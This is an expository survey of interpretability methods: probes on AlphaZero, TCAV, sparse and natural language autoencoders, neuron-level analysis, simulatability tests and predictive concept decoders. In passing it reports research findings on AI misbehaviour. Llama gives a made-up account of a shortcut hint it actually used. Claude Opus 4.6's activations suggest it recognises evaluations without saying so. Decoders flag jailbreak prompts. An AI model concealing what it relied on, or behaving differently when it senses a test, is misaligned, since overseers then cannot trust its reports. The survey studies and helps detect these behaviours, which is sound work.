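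The researchers took most of their high-level concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written formulas to score a position on features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 more specific concepts, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. A program can calculate all of these from the position, so they could label positions from 100,000 human games automatically. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for many checkpoints across a million training steps. A penalty kept most of each probe's weights at zero. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw input and others to predict random numbers.

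Probes could read many of the concepts, though many were hard to read early in training. Stockfish's total score for a position, for example, was almost unreadable at first. Probe accuracy for this score began to rise after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps.

The concepts also differed in where they appeared in the network. Probes for check and for the chance to capture the opponent's queen improved over the early layers, which suggests that the network computes possible moves there. Accuracy for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate kept rising through the whole network. Although the network was trained only to match the moves chosen by the search and to predict results, it seems to have developed some ability to look at least one move ahead.

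In well-trained networks, the overall measure of threats and the difference in material were easiest to read at an early layer and much harder to read later. The later layers may have used this information and then dropped it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Either way, a researcher who looked only at the last layer would have missed it. Other concepts were hard to read at every layer. Many of these involved pawns, possibly because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece and the penalty on the probe's weights made it hard to account for them all.

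The probes' mistakes were also informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score and found 12 positions where the prediction favoured White far more than Stockfish's score did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its scoring formula doesn't have to allow for the capture, while AlphaZero's network does. They say they found this in the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried.

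To connect the concepts to the output, they fitted a simple model that predicted AlphaZero's value from a few of Stockfish's concepts. Material began to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the fitted weights approached the piece values that beginners learn from books. The fitted model is a surrogate, so it can predict the value well even if the network computes it differently.

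Kramnik's judgement gives some independent support. Before he saw these results, he looked at samples of 100 games between different checkpoints. He judged that the 16,000-step version valued pieces crudely, that the 32,000-step version valued them solidly, and that the 64,000-step version improved on the 32,000-step one mainly in how it handled king safety. That is roughly the order in which the concepts began to predict the value.

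In a second training run, the concepts appeared at very similar times and in very similar places in the network. The network's choice of moves varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical chess opening, Black has two main replies at the third move, which chess players consider about equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave the other reply more than 85%.

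McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation. A probe could not distinguish a network that represents a concept from one that represents something that tends to accompany it. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires an intervention, and chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, moving a queen that shields its king from attack also puts the king in check. The study is therefore strong evidence that a network can develop readable human concepts without human data, but weaker evidence about how it chooses its moves.

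Stockfish's concepts are also limited to what people already knew about chess. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that people did not know. The researchers found patterns in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and extracted new concepts from the network's activations. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system. They then had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated the concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them. If a network does hold such knowledge, a list of the pieces that mattered to one move would be a poor way to find it.

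### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), goes a step further than a probe by asking whether a concept affects the output. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos, run the network on both, and record the activations at one layer.
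2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept vector, v. It is scaled to length 1.
3. Take a photo of a zebra and compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations at that layer.
4. Multiply the gradient by the concept vector, entry by entry, and add up the results. This is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes when the activations move slightly towards "striped".
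5. Repeat this for every zebra photo. The TCAV score is the share of photos for which the directional derivative is positive.

```
S(x)       = ∇h(z) · v
TCAV score = (class examples with S(x) > 0) / (all class examples)
```

In these formulas, z is the layer's activations on the photo x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score.

Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient for one photo is (2, −1), and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so this photo counts towards the score. With a gradient of (1, −1), the derivative would be −0.2 and the photo would not count. If three out of four zebra photos have a positive derivative, the score is 0.75, regardless of the size of the derivatives.

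Even a random set of photos will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos for comparison, and drop the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" appeared important for classifying zebras until this test ruled it out.

For the small network, the gradient of the output with respect to (h1, h2) is always (1, 0). The concept vector for x3 should be (0, 1), which gives a directional derivative of 0. If the vector is correct, TCAV can therefore distinguish a concept that someone can read out from one that affects the output. But suppose x1 and x2 are on in all the examples of x3. The classifier may then produce a vector such as (0.6, 0.8), which gives a derivative of 0.6 on every input and a TCAV score of 1, even though x3 doesn't affect the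 output. Repeating the procedure with new random examples wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the concept examples.

On two widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras, as expected. It also linked the concept "female" to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the classifiers to recognise gender. For "dumbbell", 30 photos per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered. This matched earlier pictures of what the network had learned, which showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

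Kim and colleagues also built a test with a roughly known answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photos with a caption printed on them, and varied how often the caption was correct. Then they removed the captions. A network that could still recognise cabs must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results for each network. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps for two of the networks, made with integrated gradients and another gradient method. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison is slightly unfair to saliency maps, since TCAV produces a number and people had to judge the maps by eye, although saliency maps are made for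 people to look at.

The method was also useful in medicine. A network graded photos of retinas for diabetic eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4, and for grade 4 the concepts that doctors use had high TCAV scores. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease also scored fairly high, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would have liked to tell the model to give that sign less weight. She could hardly have said this about a pixel. (Concept bottleneck models, which developers design to predict named concepts first and the output from those, would let her do it.)

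### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV can only find concepts that a researcher has thought to look for. Researchers can instead check what each unit responds to, but many units in language models respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

The usual explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across many units, so that the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a second network, trained to turn a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the activations from the list. In its simplest form:

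```
c    = max(0, E·z + e)                      the code, one number per dictionary unit
ẑ    = c1·d1 + c2·d2 + c3·d3 + ... + b      the rebuilt activations
loss = |z − ẑ|² + λ·(c1 + c2 + c3 + ...)
```

Training determines E, e, b and the directions d1, d2, d3 and so on, which all have length 1. The first term of the loss is the error in reconstructing the activations, and the second is a penalty on active dictionary units, weighted by λ.

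Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. The second code has the lower loss, and it has one active unit instead of two. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for "striped", the autoencoder has found it without anyone supplying examples of stripes.

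The loss does not measure meaning, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could make sense of the directions. A person or a language model adds the labels afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which a dictionary unit is most active and writing a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, someone uses it to predict how active the unit will be on other text. A description can score well by capturing something that merely correlates with what the unit responds to, and then fail when the text changes. For example, the label "x1 is on" for h1 would pass if the test included no input with x1 on and x2 off.

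Despite this, many dictionary units seem to correspond to recognisable things, including people, places, grammatical patterns and behaviours that matter for safety. Since no one chose these concepts in advance, they are probably the best argument that a network's concepts are there to find. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were applying dictionary learning to models with billions of parameters.

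### Descriptions in ordinary language

A list of labelled units still takes an expert to interpret. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives this as the reason its newer method produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the details in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one point in a text, in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to rebuild the activations:

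```
loss = average of |z − reconstructor(description)|²
```

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. This reward alone would not keep the descriptions readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The reconstructions captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after the training on summaries, and 60% to 80% by the end.

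The method has helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers suspected that some training examples had paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found them. In another test, they asked AI agents to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the model's training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

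Concept-based methods may also reveal things that a model never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They counted a transcript if the description at any of 50 random points mentioned a test. They counted more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, the model never wrote about a test. They also counted two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The measure is incomplete, since on one evaluation the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it.

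But the descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and so were claims that recurred at several points in the text. A deeper problem, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, is that the verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could draw its own inferences and describe something that the activations do not encode.

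*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the reconstructor only needs the description to identify the activations. In the small network, the verbalizer could describe the hidden activations (1, 1) with the sentence "all three inputs affect the output". If it used that sentence only for (1, 1), the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false.

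Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. In another experiment, the model's instructions indicated that it would get a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the activations affected the choice, but notes that they might encode the instructions or a leaning towards certain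 outputs, and not a belief. Similarly, descriptions suggesting that the model thinks it is being tested could come from activations that only reflect the format of a benchmark. This objection seems right, because the edits support the claim that something in the activations contributes to the output, but don't establish what it represents.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the descriptions less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in experiments on the open models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. Chen slowed the increase by modelling the range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction, and training the verbalizer on the probability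 this assigned to the actual activations.

A simpler worry is that the verbalizer may just be paraphrasing the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a partial check using 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models, before this fine-tuning, still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying can't explain that, although a verbalizer might have guessed the word from hints in the text.

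### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders and verbalizers both require researchers to use a second model to interpret the network. In 2026, several groups argued that the second model may be unnecessary, at least for the hidden units (usually called neurons) in a language model's MLP blocks, which work like the hidden layer of the small network. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's units.

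The boldest version of the argument is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find an early and influential example of superposition, an image network in which a "car" concept seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later part of the network reads the combination back out. On this view, most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs began with a single job and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

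Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference, but Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate also depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

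Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they will be active. To test how many neurons matter at once, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons that one large model had selected for a word in each layer. The model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

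That result came from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and within the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many per word as the smallest. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation of one output may involve more neurons than a person can take in.

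Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that part of the earlier trouble came from labelling neurons by what activates them. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Those subjects look unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

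In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

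Neurons chosen in this way have some practical use without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for, and has examples of it, may therefore still be better off with a probe.

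## The case for output prediction as the test of understanding

Anyone can check a prediction of a model's output by running the model. Labels for neurons and attribution scores for words are harder to check, and researchers disagree about what would count as checking them. This difference is the main reason to judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do.

Testing prediction also requires no agreement on what an explanation is. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, noted that there was no settled formal definition, and that most evaluations relied on people knowing a good explanation when they saw one. Two people who disagree about whether an explanation of a loan model has to mention its hidden units can still agree on which applicants the model rejected, and therefore on which of them predicted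 its decisions better.

People who rely on a model also mostly need to know what it will do. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants to know how it will handle the next patient. The staff can't learn this from testing alone because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, go further and treat successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. This claim is more open to dispute because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways.

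Researchers use prediction in three ways. They may test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs. They may fit a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the outputs, and study it. Or they may train a second network to predict the model's behaviour from its activations.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests for human observers. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would need to change for the model to give a different output. For the small network, a forward question is what it outputs on (1, 0, 1), and the answer is 0. A counterfactual question is how to change that output to 1, and the answer is to switch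 on x2.

In later work on counterfactual simulation, researchers mostly change the input themselves and ask what the model will now output, instead of asking people to invent edits. Hase and Bansal found this easier to do on a large scale.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs. To find out how much the explanation contributed, researchers have the observer predict the same outputs twice, first without it and then with it:

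```
gain            = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)
```

The first round matters because people can often predict the outputs of a model they know nothing about, for example by assuming that it is right or that a small change to the input won't change the output.

Suppose an observer sees that the small network outputs 1 on (1, 1, 1) and has to predict its output when each input is switched off in turn. The correct output is 0 without x1 or without x2, and 1 without x3. With no explanation, the observer assumes that nothing changes, predicts 1 each time and is right once. The observer then reads that the output was 1 because x1 and x2 were on, and gets all three right. Accuracy rises from 1/3 to 1, so the gain is 2/3 and the normalised gain is 1.

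Now suppose the explanation is that all three inputs had to be on. The observer predicts 0 each time and is right twice, so the gain is 1/3 and the normalised gain is 0.5. This explanation is false, but it scores half the maximum because it is wrong about only one input.

The normalised version comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Normalising makes easy and hard tests comparable, since an observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. An improvement from 70% to 79% and one from 90% to 93% both have a normalised gain of 0.3.

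### Explanations that give away the answer

Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation contains the output. Hase and Bansal give the example of LIME, whose explanations include a predicted probability that the observer can copy. They found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same inputs that were explained. Written explanations can also leak the answer, as when a model explains its verdict on a film review by saying the review is positive. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore developed a measure that controls for leaks when estimating how much such explanations help an observer.

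Hase and Bansal avoided the problem by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, or of one that judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so a student who always judged the review or person correctly would have predicted only 50% of its outputs.

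Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data, where students averaged 71% without explanations. A method that compares each input with typical examples, called prototypes, raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the counterfactual tests, though it isn't strictly post-hoc because it requires training a new network to make the predictions. No other result was statistically significant. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits. They also made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance, so even the two positive results are fairly weak evidence.

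One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The network had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor, a method that finds a simple rule that nearly always holds for similar inputs, gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. The changed review replaced that word with "teary", and the network rated it negative. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so students could not infer the new rating from it.

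The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they gave higher ratings, which supports measuring prediction instead of asking people to rate explanations.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) also reports mixed evidence on attribution methods. In experiments with 1,150 participants, the benefit of a given method varied widely across three realistic scenarios.

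### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can generate its own explanation, and observers can test the explanation in the same way. In 2023, GPT-4's response to researchers was that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. When they asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

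Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used this example to argue that a sensible and factually correct explanation can give people the wrong idea of a model. They had language models write follow-up questions to each explanation, and asked people what answer, if any, the explanation implied. They then computed two scores from the questions for which it implied one:

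```
precision  = share of those questions where the model gave the implied answer
generality = 1 − average similarity between two of those questions
```

Generality matters because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question isn't very useful. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

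As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation. But they did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the 80% was due to the explanations.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds this baseline and tests much newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answers about similar cases, with and without the explanation.

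The choice of similar cases matters greatly. Suppose a model outputs that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with an explanation that compares their weights. To predict whether it will also output that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. The researchers avoided this problem by using 7,000 pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age group and blood pressure.

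Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement, compared with the actual 36%.

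The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, including a drop from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. This may be right, since the gain fell in all five families, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply.

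In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An average gain is not enough for someone who needs to rule out such cases.

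### Human and model observers

Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it to a computer that can run them. A person could hardly use them to predict anything. An explanation that improves one kind of observer's predictions may therefore do little for another's. The predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were all language models, so its results may not apply to human observers.

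In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of observer. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and explained its answers. Then 28 volunteers predicted its answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

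Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's output, but a two-point gain on 700 follow-up questions could easily be chance. The jump in confidence is worrying if accuracy barely changed. The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

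Language models acting as observers gained far more. A weaker model improved by about 30 points on average and a stronger one by about 15, since the stronger model predicted better without explanations and had less room to improve. The models could also decline to guess, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Researchers use models as observers because they are cheap, but these results suggest that models may be a poor substitute for people.

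### Comparing different kinds of explanation

Researchers can use output prediction to compare very different kinds of explanation on a common scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attribution scores with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three small open models answered a question about a passage, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict their answers to another question about the same passage. An attribution method identified the parts of the passage that most influenced the first answer, and the researchers turned its results into sentences using either a fixed template or a language model. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

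| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution result, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
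| The most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Even the word that the attribution method ranks highest seems to give too little information on its own to predict the model's output. Attributions rewritten in fluent wording did much worse than the plain sentences.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 points on average. Much of the gain must therefore come from information about the passage that helps GPT-5-mini work out what any competent model would answer. The reasoning may also leak some of the model's answers. In one example that Hong and Roth print, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the remark that the passage doesn't mention that office, which nearly gives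 away the model's answer that the passage doesn't say.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model predicts the original model's outputs itself, without an observer who has to work from an explanation. To build one, a researcher runs the original model on many inputs, records its outputs, and fits a simpler model to them, such as a short decision tree. The tree learns from those outputs rather than the correct answers, so it should copy the original model's mistakes too. The researcher then measures how often the two models agree on new inputs.

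A global surrogate has to match the model across the whole range of inputs, unlike the local surrogates that LIME and Anchor build. An auditor could build a global surrogate for a bank's loan model without seeing the model's weights.

How good the copy is depends on what it has to match. If LIME gives all eight of the small network's inputs equal weight, its linear model becomes a global surrogate, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25. The surrogate's output never equals the network's, but if we count values above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, the two agree on all eight inputs. That could be enough for an auditor who cares only about which loans the bank approves, but not for one who needs the exact scores.

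A surrogate can also fail on inputs unlike the ones used to build it. If x3 always equals x1 in the recorded data, the rule "x2 and x3" matches the network perfectly on that data but can fail on inputs where x1 and x3 differ.

A surrogate is useful to a person only if they can read it. A neural network that copies a larger one takes less compute to run but is hardly easier to understand. Such copies can still help researchers test explanations. In their comparison of explanations, Hong and Roth also trained a smaller "student" model to copy each model's answers, with and without the explanations as additional training data. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently made the student a better copy. The template sentences, which had helped GPT-5-mini a good deal, did not reliably help the student.

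### Predictive concept decoders

The prediction tests so far don't use the model's activations, which may contain information about its behaviour that its written explanations leave out. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while limiting the information the system uses to an amount a person can inspect.

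The system has two parts. The encoder compresses the activations at each token into a few active concepts, and the decoder answers questions about the model using only those concepts:

```
concepts = TopK(E·z + e)
answer   = decoder(R·concepts, question)
```

Here z is the activations from one layer, and E, e and R are learned during training. E contains 32,768 directions, each standing for one possible concept. TopK keeps the 16 strongest at each token and sets the rest to zero, and R converts the result into input for the decoder. The decoder is a copy of the model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a few additional trainable weights. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder receives the encoder's output instead of the original activations, so researchers can trace its answers back to the concepts.

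Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on web text, which they cut into passages of 48 tokens. The model read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed the activations from the last 16 of those, and the decoder had to predict the remaining 16 tokens of the passage. The target was the real text, because training the decoder to match the model's own predictions gave slightly worse results. At this stage, the decoder learns what the activations reveal about the coming text, which is related to what the model will do but not identical to it.

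They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. They took the labels from conversations in which the model's answers to several questions consistently pointed to the same assumption. The decoder could also answer questions about age and gender, which were not part of this training. It did about as well as LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads all the activations.

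*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay by one of the system's developers, gives the broader argument for this approach. A system that can predict a model's behaviour from its activations must have learned something about the model's internal structure, and researchers can improve the system by adding data and computing power. The limited list of concepts is meant to make some of that knowledge available to people, because otherwise the assistant might understand the model very well while its users learned nothing.

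In one test, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number that it couldn't recall, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, its answers tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama's own answers did. But the decoder did best when the researchers removed the limit on concepts and let it read the activations directly, which left no list of concepts for a person to inspect.

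Results were similarly uneven for prompts that trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. On one type of prompt, the decoder identified what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. On another type, the decoder's success rate more than tripled without the limit on concepts.

The concepts can help people check a surprising answer from the decoder. When Llama refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually concern for the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder's answer cited legal liability. A concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support, but the automatic label for that concept also mentions full stops, so it may be active on many harmless requests.

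A mistake in arithmetic provides better evidence. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates or times in about 30% of such comparisons, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so in this case the decoder had picked up something that affects the output.

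More training data improved the decoder's answers, but the quality of the concepts levelled off after about 72 million tokens. By then, ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active units per token had overtaken the encoder on how well short descriptions predicted when a concept would be active. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting outputs may be easier than rebuilding activations, and so may give the encoder less to learn from.

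## The case for studying training, which asks how the model came to compute as it does

Attribution scores, concept labels and predictive decoders each describe a single set of weights. If the developers train the model again, researchers have to repeat the analysis on the new weights and may get different results. But the old and new models came from much the same training process, so an account of that process could cover both.

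Biderman and colleagues accept that knowing why a model gave a certain output on a certain input is useful, for example to a company that has to comply with the law, but they consider the question scientifically limited. Suppose a bank learns that its loan model scored an applicant low because of their postcode. The bank still doesn't know whether next year's model will use postcodes too. To predict that, it needs to know what in the data or the training procedure led the current model to use them.

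Developers who don't know how training produced a model's behavior tend to repair the finished product. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the images more varied but left the bias in the model.

### Predicting, intervening on and designing training

Biderman and colleagues name three abilities that would show progress towards a theory of training, each harder than the one before. The easiest is to predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already do this for the loss, which follows regular curves (scaling laws) as models and computing budgets grow. They can't yet do it for most other properties. For example, no one can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise.

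It is harder to notice that a training run is going wrong and redirect it. Barez and colleagues describe several partial successes. In one, researchers found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and limited how much that trait grew by adjusting the activations during further training. No published system yet monitors and corrects a large training run from start to finish.

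The hardest task is to choose a property in advance and design a training procedure that reliably produces it. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match their share of that profession in the United States. Matching those shares in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues report that no known training method achieves the goal.

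They treat these abilities as signs of understanding, not its purpose. A researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training procedure by trying many, without knowing why the curve fits or the procedure works.

### Sudden changes as the unit of study

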